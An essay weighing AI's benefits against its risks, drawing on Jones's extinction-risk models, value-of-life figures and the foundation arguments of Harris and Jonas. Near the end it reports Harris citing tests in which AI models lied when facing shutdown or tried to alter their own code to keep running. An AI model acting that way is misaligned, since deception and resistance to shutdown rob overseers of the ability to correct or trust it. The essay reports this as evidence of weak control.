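# Do the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, or can the risks destroy what the benefits depend on?

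## The question and the ideas it needs

The debate about the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether societies should keep building more capable AI systems, how fast, and within what limits. Supporters expect medical advances and faster economic growth. Critics fear harms ranging from fraud and unemployment to human extinction. Public debate is usually about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

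Finance officials argued in those terms in Bangkok in October 2026, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that without safeguards "the risks may exceed the opportunities". Erin Browne, an undersecretary at the US Treasury, complained that the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to opportunities such as AI. Pollsters use the same wording, and in the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 34% of respondents said the benefits outweigh the risks.

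Anyone who asks whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks assumes that we can measure gains and losses on a common scale, and so compare a cured cancer, a lost job and a fallen government. They also assume that a large enough gain makes up for any loss. Neither assumption causes much trouble with most technologies. For example, cars kill people but also get people to hospital, and road planners compare the two without much hesitation.

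A rival question is whether the loss could remove the conditions for enjoying the gain. Suppose an employer offers a roofer a pay rise to work without a harness. The rise is worth having, but if she falls and dies, she can't spend it, however large it is. Her death is a loss in itself, and it also cancels the gain. People who fear the same for a whole society sometimes borrow the technology critic Tristan Harris's image of a skyscraper of benefits on an undermined foundation, which Omoro quotes in *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*.

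Still, roofers do risk falls for pay. Whether this roofer should refuse seems to depend on how likely a fall is and how large the pay rise is, which is the kind of comparison the first question was about.

### Expected value

The standard tool for such choices is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a firm is considering a project with a 90% chance of gaining $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $500 million. The expected value, in millions of dollars, is (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) = 40, so a firm that goes by expected value alone will go ahead, although the possible loss is five times the possible gain. If the chance of loss were 20%, the expected value would be (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 500) = −20, and the firm should refuse.

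In general, if the gain is G, the loss is L and the probability of the loss is p, the expected value is (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive when p is less than G / (G + L). For the firm, that threshold is 100/600, or about 17%. The threshold shrinks as L grows, but it never reaches zero while L is finite. If the loss is a million times the gain, the firm should still accept the risk when the probability of the loss is below about one in a million.

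Philosophers and economists usually replace dollars with "utility", which measures how much someone prefers an outcome, or should prefer it, to the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility as the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility can reflect the fact that a $500 million loss that bankrupts the firm may be far more than five times as bad as a $100 million gain is good. It still requires a common scale. The encyclopedia's companion entry, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), explains that the theory needs a function that assigns a real number to every consequence, and that critics reply that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that no such number exists for comparing them.

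The idea that a good enough chance of gain can justify risking any loss also has an exact form, the continuity axiom. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* states it using three outcomes, where A is better than B and B is better than C. According to the axiom, there is always some probability, short of certainty, at which a rational person would be indifferent between getting B for sure and taking a gamble that yields A with that probability and C otherwise. People accept such gambles even when C is death and A is only slightly better than B. For example, someone who drops a £5 note while crossing a street may go back for it, which slightly raises their chance of being killed by a car.

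Stefánsson then changes the example. Let B be a wonderful society, let A be that same society plus one person living one more minute of happy life, and let C be the end of humanity. Many people feel that a rational planner could refuse to give up B for a chance of A and a risk of C, however good the odds. The £5 note example shows that people take risks with this structure, but not that refusing them would be irrational. Stefánsson adds that someone going back for a banknote may not even think of the danger.

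### The value of a statistical life

To put the roofer's choice into numbers, we need a monetary value for the risk of death. Governments use the value of a statistical life, the sum a society will spend to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases it on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying next year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove that chance, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

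The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year. Its page *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) shows the figure rising with prices and real incomes, from $9.1 million in 2012 to more than $10 million in 2017. Authors who use a round $10 million are therefore using a lower value than the department now does.

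If the roofer's extra risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and the rise is $2,000, the expected cost is $1,420 and she comes out about $580 ahead. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $14,200 and she should turn the money down. Both answers are reasonable, but the $14.2 million figure behind them comes from small risks to many people. Hardly anyone would accept that sum to die tomorrow. Applying the figure to a large risk for one person, or to a risk that everyone runs at once, requires a further argument.

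Not every American regulator now uses such a figure. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency's stated reason was that the dollar comparisons conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The same article notes that Congress, in the Clean Air Act of 1970, had already directed the agency to regulate without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health benefits.

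### Existential catastrophe and foundations

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a loss short of extinction must be both permanent and drastic to meet it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "catastrophic risk" for a broader class, which begins at roughly several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Humanity could still recover from a disaster on that scale, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

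*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the probability of an existential outcome through a catastrophe as p(1 − Q), where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids the existential outcome. With made-up numbers, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of recovery give 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Two people who agree that AI might well cause a catastrophe can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more on the probability of an existential outcome, simply because they disagree about recovery.

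The paper also argues that biological survival is not enough, because people might live on after permanently losing any power to change their situation. This widens the concept of existential catastrophe. Anyone who argues that AI threatens such a catastrophe has to explain how humanity's options would become *permanently* unavailable, which is much harder than describing how AI could cause a bad decade. The paper does not claim that advanced AI leads inevitably to extinction.

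A foundation is something that must survive for anyone to enjoy the benefits at all. Living people are the obvious example, but working institutions and shared trust also count, since people get little use from a wage if no shop accepts the currency, or from a legal right if no court will enforce it. Foundations differ in how many people depend on them. The roofer's life is the foundation of everything she will ever enjoy, but her neighbours can carry on without her. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys the foundation for everyone. Other foundations fall between these extremes because they can fail in one country or for a few years, and an argument about human extinction may not apply to them unchanged.

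### Three kinds of harm

Fraud can do two different kinds of damage. Dir.bg's *Световната икономика губи до $1 трлн. годишно от цифрови измами* reports estimates that digital fraud of every sort costs the world between $500 billion and $1 trillion a year, and Georgieva's warning that AI gives criminals new openings. She conceded that nobody can stop fraud entirely and called for ways to limit the damage and help victims. Thailand's finance minister wanted banks, telecom operators and digital platforms to act together to prevent fraud and recover victims' money. One kind of damage can be compensated, such as when a criminal uses an AI-cloned voice to empty someone's account and the bank refunds the money, leaving the victim roughly back where she started.

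Other harms are irreversible. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI system to read scans, the system misses a tumour, and a patient dies whom doctors could have saved. A court can award money to the family but cannot bring him back. He has lost everything, but society has not. The hospital still stands, engineers can find the fault, and the repaired system may save other people. Terrible as such harm is, governments weigh it against benefits whenever they use the value of a statistical life. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this comparison fails for an existential catastrophe, because humanity cannot learn from the mistake and put better safeguards in place afterwards.

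Counting harm to a foundation makes fraud relevant again. UA.News' *Bank of England and IMF heads warn of cyber threat to trust*, citing The Guardian, reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the same Bangkok meetings that society cannot function without trust in money. Georgieva feared that the scale of online fraud could drive people out of the formal financial system. In a1.ro's fuller version of that report, *FMI trage un semnal de alarmă!*, she recalls life behind the Iron Curtain, where people who distrusted the system kept their dollars in a shoebox under the bed. A bank can refund one stolen deposit, but if enough thefts persuade people that no deposit is safe, refunds stop being a remedy because they are paid as deposits.

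Both officials were describing a danger, but neither reported that trust had already collapsed, and some of the evidence from the same meetings points the other way. Dir.bg cites Thai central bank figures showing that fraud losses fell from more than 43 billion baht in 2024 to 32 billion in 2025 and a little over 9 billion in the first half of 2026. The bank's governor credited the drop to coordinated action. Trust in banks is a foundation that people can defend and, after some failures, rebuild, so harm to a foundation isn't always irreversible. The patient's death, by contrast, was irreversible but did not destroy the hospital.

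### Two families of view

On the *weighing view*, AI's benefits and risks belong on one scale and the balance decides. People who hold this view can still favor strict limits on AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model in which AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual chance of ending the world. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports that, in this model, people with one standard attitude to risk would accept about a one-in-three chance of human extinction over 40 years in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption. If the danger doubled, the best choice for the same people would be never to run the AI. More risk-averse people would accept only about a 4% chance of extinction, but this limit depends on the benefits. If AI also halved mortality, they would accept 25% or more. Jones does not offer these numbers as forecasts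 or recommendations.

On the *threshold view*, nobody should accept risks of a certain kind or size, whatever the benefits. Most versions allow trade-offs below that limit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lets institutions trade one good against another once everyone has a guaranteed minimum, but restricts how far other gains can compensate for a shortfall. It lists several ways to do this, including veto rights, lexical priority (a ranking in which no amount of a lower good makes up for any loss of a higher one) and steep penalties. A steep but finite penalty is still a form of weighing, so the threshold view overlaps with views that weigh benefits against risks. Bostrom's rule is stricter. It tells us to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, so no ordinary gain can justify any extra risk of one. Stefánsson constructs a milder position, which allows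 ordinary trade-offs among non-catastrophic outcomes but accepts gambles on catastrophe only where the possible improvement is very large. He considers it "too extreme" to refuse every such gamble, however large the possible improvement.

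## The case for weighing benefits against risks

People who hold the weighing view usually begin by pointing out that nobody can choose a future free of risk. More capable AI may harm the societies that build it, but if they refuse to build it, people will go on dying of diseases that it might have helped to cure. Since either choice can lead to deaths, they think it is sensible to compare the two and take the better one.

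### Refusing a technology also costs lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could fix common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

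On the weighing view, a decision to build or stop AI should count the deaths AI would prevent as well as the deaths it would cause. This doesn't require the stronger claim that leaving a cure undiscovered is murder, which few people would accept.

Take again the hospital that uses an AI system to read scans. Suppose its doctors, working alone, miss 40 tumours in every 10,000 patients, and every miss is fatal. With the AI's help, they catch 15 of those tumours but miss 5 others they would have found by themselves, so deaths fall to 30. The families of those five have a real grievance and know whom to blame, while the 15 people who live because of the AI will probably never know that it saved them. A manager who looks only at the harm the AI causes will switch it off, and ten more patients in every 10,000 will die.

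Andreessen directs much of his anger at the precautionary principle, which in its strict form tells regulators to block any activity that might do serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. He blames the principle for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The example shows why strict precaution gives poor guidance. A country that rejects reactors still needs electricity, and if it burns coal instead, it accepts air pollution and mining accidents. A regulator who applies the strict principle evenly has to forbid both reactors and coal. To choose between them, she has to compare how many people each would harm and how much electricity each would provide.

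A fixed limit on risk has a similar problem when no option meets it. Suppose a society refuses any chance of catastrophe above 1%, then learns that the chance is 2% if it builds advanced AI and 3% if it doesn't, because AI would have helped to stop pandemics. The limit rules out both options, but under Bostrom's rule the society should choose the one with the lower chance of catastrophe. Bostrom has compared developing AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

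Fortune (2023) answered Andreessen's manifesto by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. That reply works better for specialised medical software than for general-purpose models, because delaying a general-purpose model delays it for cancer researchers and fraudsters alike. The magazine also asked about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen's position is weaker here, because anyone who counts the deaths caused by delay also has to count the deaths caused by AI, even if they think the risks are small. Yet he lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

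### What supporters expect from AI

Andreessen had set out the benefits a few months earlier in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen and Casado (2023), in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, present its claim that AI can "make everything we care about better". Carrigan (2024), in *Marc Andreessen’s vision of the digital daemon*, quotes passages in which Andreessen looks forward to curing all diseases and to interstellar travel, and expects sympathetic machines to make the world "warmer and nicer". Prakash (2023) reports Andreessen's prediction that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor.

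Promises of this kind are hard to weigh because an expected value calculation needs figures for both the gain and its probability, and these passages give neither.

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though he also says he spends much of his time on the risks. He imagines AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in its first five to ten years.

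In biology, he estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. He argues that a shortage of talent limits the rate of these discoveries. The same few researchers make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If he is right and AI supplies that talent, the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold, and biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

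Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for cells to grow. Animal experiments can take months, human trials often take years, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. But he thinks very effective drugs could get through trials quickly, like the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei's hopes include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

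Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and they describe a world in which everything goes right. The tenfold figure seems to be the weakest step in his argument. The history of CRISPR suggests that more or cleverer biologists would have found gene editing sooner, but it doesn't show whether they would have doubled the rate of discovery or multiplied it by ten.

Amodei does not think that the benefits settle the matter. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a warning about imminent risks. In the essay, Amodei recalls the advances he had hoped for in biology, economic development and peace, then turns to the dangers that people must get through first. He and Andreessen both expect enormous benefits from AI, but they disagree about how much attention the risks deserve.

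### What researchers have measured so far

Economists have found clear gains from AI on particular tasks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites Noy and Zhang (2023), who report substantial improvements in professional writing, with the largest gains among initially weaker writers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) report higher productivity in customer support, where inexperienced workers gained most. Both studies cover narrow tasks over fairly short periods.

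Broader measures are more disappointing. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited in the same review, found that people took up chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours changed little in the first years. Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity only modestly in the near term, and warns that cutting costs is not the same as improving welfare. Even the direction of the effect on jobs varies between studies. Albanesi and colleagues (2025) linked AI exposure in Europe to employment growth, mostly in highly skilled occupations and before generative AI arrived, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption reduced employment in local US labour markets.

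Optimists reasonably argue that the weak figures may reflect a delay. When a major technology arrives, firms may first have to reorganise their work and retrain their staff, so the costs appear in the statistics before the benefits. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. But a disappointing figure today fits both a slow start and a small eventual effect, so we can't tell from it which to expect. Babina and colleagues (2024) found that firms that invest in AI tend to have higher sales and more new products, though growing firms may simply have more money to spend on AI.

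In science, supporters can point to rapid gains in AI capabilities. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that biology, physics and mathematics have seen similar gains. But his company sells AI models, and he is describing capabilities rather than benefits. A software company can produce far more code without making its customers much better off.

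The largest benefits that supporters claim for AI are still forecasts, but medicine already has a famous success in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle but concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. A protein's shape can help chemists design a drug, but doctors still have to test the drug on patients, and Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months.

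### Jones's first model

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) uses two models to derive how much extinction risk the benefits would justify if the forecasts came true. The limits mentioned earlier come from these models.

In the simpler model, a planner decides once and for all to let an advanced AI run for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, so it rises from c₀ to c₀ × exp(gT). Each year also carries a probability δ of human extinction, so the probability of surviving all T years is exp(−δT). If δ is 1% and the AI runs for 40 years, that probability is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone enjoys the higher consumption permanently.

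Let u(c) be the utility of a year in which a person consumes c, and let extinction have a utility of zero. The planner then chooses T to maximise

exp(−δT) × u(c₀ × exp(gT)).

Population size and the planner's discount rate only multiply this expression by a constant, so they do not affect the best T.

Now consider one more year of AI. It brings a probability δ of losing everything, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit adds u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue while the gain exceeds the cost and stop when they are equal. Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule

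v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones estimates it from the usual US value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left and her life is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is currently about 6.

With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10. Since v(c) starts at 6, the planner should start the AI and let it run until v(c) has risen to 10. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, while the growth adds 10%. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss doubles to 12%, which is more than the growth adds. Jones finds that at this level of risk the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever her attitude to risk.

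### Diminishing marginal utility

When the AI is worth starting, the planner also needs to know how quickly v(c) rises as people get richer. This depends on diminishing marginal utility, which means that extra consumption adds less to a person's welfare the richer she already is. A second coat helps her less than the first, and a tenth barely helps. She also has more to lose by dying, because her life is more comfortable.

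Jones measures the strength of this effect with a parameter γ (gamma), which economists also use as a measure of risk aversion. His utility function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

or u(c) = ū + log c when γ is exactly 1. The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones sets it so that v(c) equals 6 at today's level of consumption, which he counts as 1. An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ). If consumption doubles, the next dollar is therefore worth half as much when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

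When γ is 1 (log utility), v(c) is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 only after consumption has grown about 55-fold, which raises log c by 4. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, so the planner should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, US output per person has grown roughly 18-fold since 1870.

When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled and 6.9 if it rose tenfold, and can never reach 7. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%. The planner should stop the AI after four and a half years and accept an extinction risk of only about 4%. When γ is 3, she should stop it after 2.4 years, with consumption up by 27% and a risk of about 2%.

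Jones writes that the annual risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". The growth rate is also an assumption, and it is deliberately generous, since the US economy has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. The value of 6 for a year of life has a firmer basis because it comes from figures that US agencies use, although the model applies them to a risk that everyone faces at once.

Jones wanted to show how the answer depends on the inputs, and he found that it varies a great deal. Using his model to set policy would require knowing the annual probability of extinction to within a factor of two, and he says our uncertainty surely includes both 1% and 2%.

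The answer also varies with income. If γ is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth 7 × 0.5 − 1, or 2.5, years of her own consumption. At a 2% annual risk, where g/δ is 5, she should therefore want the AI to run for a while, although the average American should not. Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption would do more for them.

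### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Jones calculates the cut-off risk, the highest probability of extinction at which the planner should still adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200.

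| Cut-off risk in Jones | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The γ = 2 column is easiest to follow in terms of total welfare, the sum of discounted utility over all future years. Jones's formula gives 325 units without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. If the risk of extinction is δ, going ahead with AI is worth (1 − δ) × 341.7, which exceeds 325 if δ is below 4.9%.

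Infinite consumption raises the total only to 350, and the cut-off to 7.1%. The gain is small because, when γ is 2, a year of life already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, and ordinary growth would close much of that gap in time. Log utility and anything less curved have no ceiling, and Jones finds that the planner should then accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption. He calls this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 10% for fast growth without longer lives.

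Halving the death rate has a much larger effect, raising total welfare to about 458 units and the cut-off to 29%. This is because money can only improve years that people would have lived anyway, and each of those years is already close to its maximum utility. Medicine adds years, each worth nearly 7 units to someone rich. In Jones's set-up, the lower death rate increases the discounted number of years lived by a third, from 50 to about 67 for each person now alive, counting those born later.

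Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both change the chance that a person will be alive in a given year, so a planner can weigh one directly against the other. He gives the example of a world where the same number of people are born every year, consumption stays constant and future lives count as much as present ones. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan there, a planner who added up all the life-years should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, because a 50% chance of twice as many life-years has the same expected total.

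These results imply that if γ is 2 or more, even spectacular productivity gains could justify only a few percentage points of extinction risk. Justifying a risk of 25% would take medical advances like those Amodei forecasts, and the evidence for such forecasts is still thin. Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay the AI while researchers make it safer, and that his cut-offs apply only once they can't reduce the risk any further.

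He also mentions that his planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would reject this, and if they are right, the cut-offs could be lower.

Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the cut-off for acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change the death rate, because more future welfare is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, the cut-off rises from about 30% to 91%, because future people would also live longer.

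The acceptable risk depends just as much on how a planner values additional people. Harsimony reworked the model so that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. In this version, a planner who values every additional person equally should accept a 52% risk. If each additional person counts for less as the population grows, the figure falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly that value declines.

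Harsimony also points out that using such cut-offs repeatedly is dangerous. A society that accepts a 30% chance of extinction once will probably survive, but if it does so five times, its chance of survival falls to about 17% (0.7⁵). A rule that looks reasonable for a single decision can lead to near-certain ruin if society applies it again to every new generation of AI.

### Paying to reduce the risk

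The high value people place on their lives also makes safety worth a lot of money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it less dangerous.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the annual US output per person of about $85,000. (At the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation now uses, it would be worth $142,000.) Since the payment protects decades of remaining life, Jones suggests spreading it over time. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year could make sense, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

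Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their economic activity. He admits the comparison is rough, because the pandemic was fairly short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Still, it shows that a rich society will give up a lot of income to avoid a mortality risk well below 1%.

The right amount to spend depends on how much spending reduces the risk, as well as on willingness to pay. In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones values people's remaining life after the decade at about 120 years of consumption, so the removable half of the risk has an expected cost of 0.6 years' GDP. On his approximation, the first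 dollar spent then buys about three dollars' worth of risk reduction.

Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and the best plan in the baseline case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

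Jones concludes that we are very likely spending too little. He uses ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, without treating extinction as beyond comparison with other harms. Weighing benefits against risks can therefore require much more caution than its supporters tend to have in mind.

The inputs are again uncertain, and the least certain may be the effect of the spending, since nobody has spent anywhere near this much on AI safety. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0% to 2% and the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

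In 33.1% of the original simulations, the best plan was to spend nothing on reducing the risk. These were mostly cases in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. If the initial risk in the baseline case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar spent would buy only about 30 cents' worth of safety, so people would be better off not spending it.

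## The case that some risks cannot be offset

Jones's planner will accept some chance of extinction if the reward is large enough. Tristan Harris thinks people who accept this trade overlook that the reward depends on avoiding the disaster. Harris was a design ethicist at Google and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit. He had criticised social media for years when, in January 2023, contacts at AI companies rang to warn him that far more capable systems were coming. Since then he has argued for a version of the threshold view in talks and podcasts.

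### Harris's argument

The skyscraper image comes from a talk Harris gave at the AI for Good Global Summit, when GPT-4 was still a leading model. Omoro reports him saying that if AI can undermine the society on which the skyscraper stands, "it won't matter how many benefits there are".

In Munich in 2025, Tristan Harris compared AI to Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks out of a wooden tower and stack them on top. In DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI*, he grants that the top of the tower looks wonderful, with new art, code and biology, but says that "you had to pull out foundational building blocks to create these new capabilities". His example is AI video, which gives people a new way to make art but leaves viewers unsure what is true.

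The two images differ in whether the risk can be removed without giving up the benefit. The owner of a skyscraper can stop whoever is digging underneath it and keep every floor, but a Jenga player can only add a block to the top by taking one from below. Voice cloning is like Jenga, because software that can restore a patient's lost voice can also imitate a bank customer. Cancer drugs are more like the skyscraper, because chemists can design them without weakening courts or banks.

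Harris made the argument more generally in March 2026, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification. Downsides can undermine the upsides, he said, "but the upsides can't prevent the downside". An AI that cures cancer would not stop another AI from escaping human control. In April he told the writer Sam Harris, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that cancer drugs can't stop a pathogen designed to wipe out humanity, but the pathogen would make the drugs irrelevant. He also asked what growth of 10–15% a year would be worth if the same AI produced cyberweapons that could bring down the financial system.

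Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. People can enjoy benefits only while certain foundations last.
2. AI can damage those foundations.
3. A benefit in one field, such as a cancer cure, does not protect against a harm in another.
4. So benefits do not count against harms to a foundation.

Benefits almost certainly depend on other things, but what they depend on varies. For example, a pension depends on decades of stable government, while a vaccinated child stays immune even if the government falls the next day.

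Harris (2025) has to show more than that AI *can* damage what its benefits depend on, since the same is true of fire. In *The Narrow Path*, an edited TED talk, he therefore separates what a technology makes possible from what its makers' incentives make probable. AI companies are racing one another, so he expects them to cut corners on safety, much as he thinks competition for attention led social media companies to harm their users. He also points to tests in which AI models lied when they learned they would be shut down, or tried to change their own code to run for longer. These tests are evidence that developers don't fully control their models, but they are much less useful for estimating the probability that a model will bring down a society.

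The dispute is over the last step. The first three steps describe what happens if something the benefits depend on is destroyed, but the conclusion is about what to do when it only might be. A roofer can accept that a fatal fall would cancel out her pay rise and still take the job. Harris needs another premise to reach his conclusion, perhaps that the danger is very likely or that nobody may gamble with something everyone depends on.

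Harris also told Hagens that AI offers "a positive infinity of benefit and a negative infinity of risk". If he meant this literally, an expected-value calculation could not show which is greater, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. The asymmetry still gives him a reason to give the risk more weight, since the disaster would destroy the benefits as well.

### The narrow path

In his TED talk, Harris credits AI with new antibiotics, drugs and materials. He doesn't want to stop it, but he describes two ways to go wrong with it.

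In the scenario Harris calls "Let It Rip", governments deregulate and developers publish their models, so that every laboratory, small business and 16-year-old has the latest AI. Everyone can share in the benefits, but Harris expects chaos, because fraudsters, hackers and people who want to do dangerous things with biology get the same tools. In "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or governments keep AI to themselves. This would prevent some misuse, but he expects it to lead to dystopia, because it would give them unprecedented wealth and power, which a state could use to watch and control its citizens. On the "narrow path" between the two, whoever has power over AI is also responsible for what it does.

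As modest first steps, he wants product liability for AI developers, limits on manipulative AI companions for children, and protection for whistleblowers. He told DLD that builders take more care when they have to pay for a collapse. He also wants more money for "societal defense", and claims that a thousand times as much goes into making AI powerful as into making it safe or protecting society. He cites the nuclear test ban and the treaty that protected the ozone layer as evidence that countries can hold back, though he admits that AI is much harder.

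Liability makes companies weigh benefits against risks, so it fits badly with the idea that benefits never count. A company that faces liability can still sell a risky product if it expects to earn more than it will pay in damages. Chaos and dystopia both threaten what the benefits depend on, so a government that tries to steer between them has to judge how much more fraud and hacking it would tolerate to keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

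Harris's argument about timing is stronger. He compares AI to the marshmallow test, in which a child who can wait gets two marshmallows instead of one. If societies deal with the dangers first, he argues, they can still have the real benefits. People who think benefits and risks can be weighed against each other could agree with this.

### Jonas on staking humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas had much the same worry about technology in general. His *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. People plough the earth and fish the sea but cannot exhaust either. Only their cities can fall, and they can build new ones. Jonas argues that all earlier ethics assumed this kind of world. Moralists taught people how to treat those around them, and took humanity's existence for granted because nobody could endanger it.

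The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up over time and are often impossible to undo. Jonas warns that this accumulation may consume "the very condition of itself", an idea close to Harris's undermined foundation.

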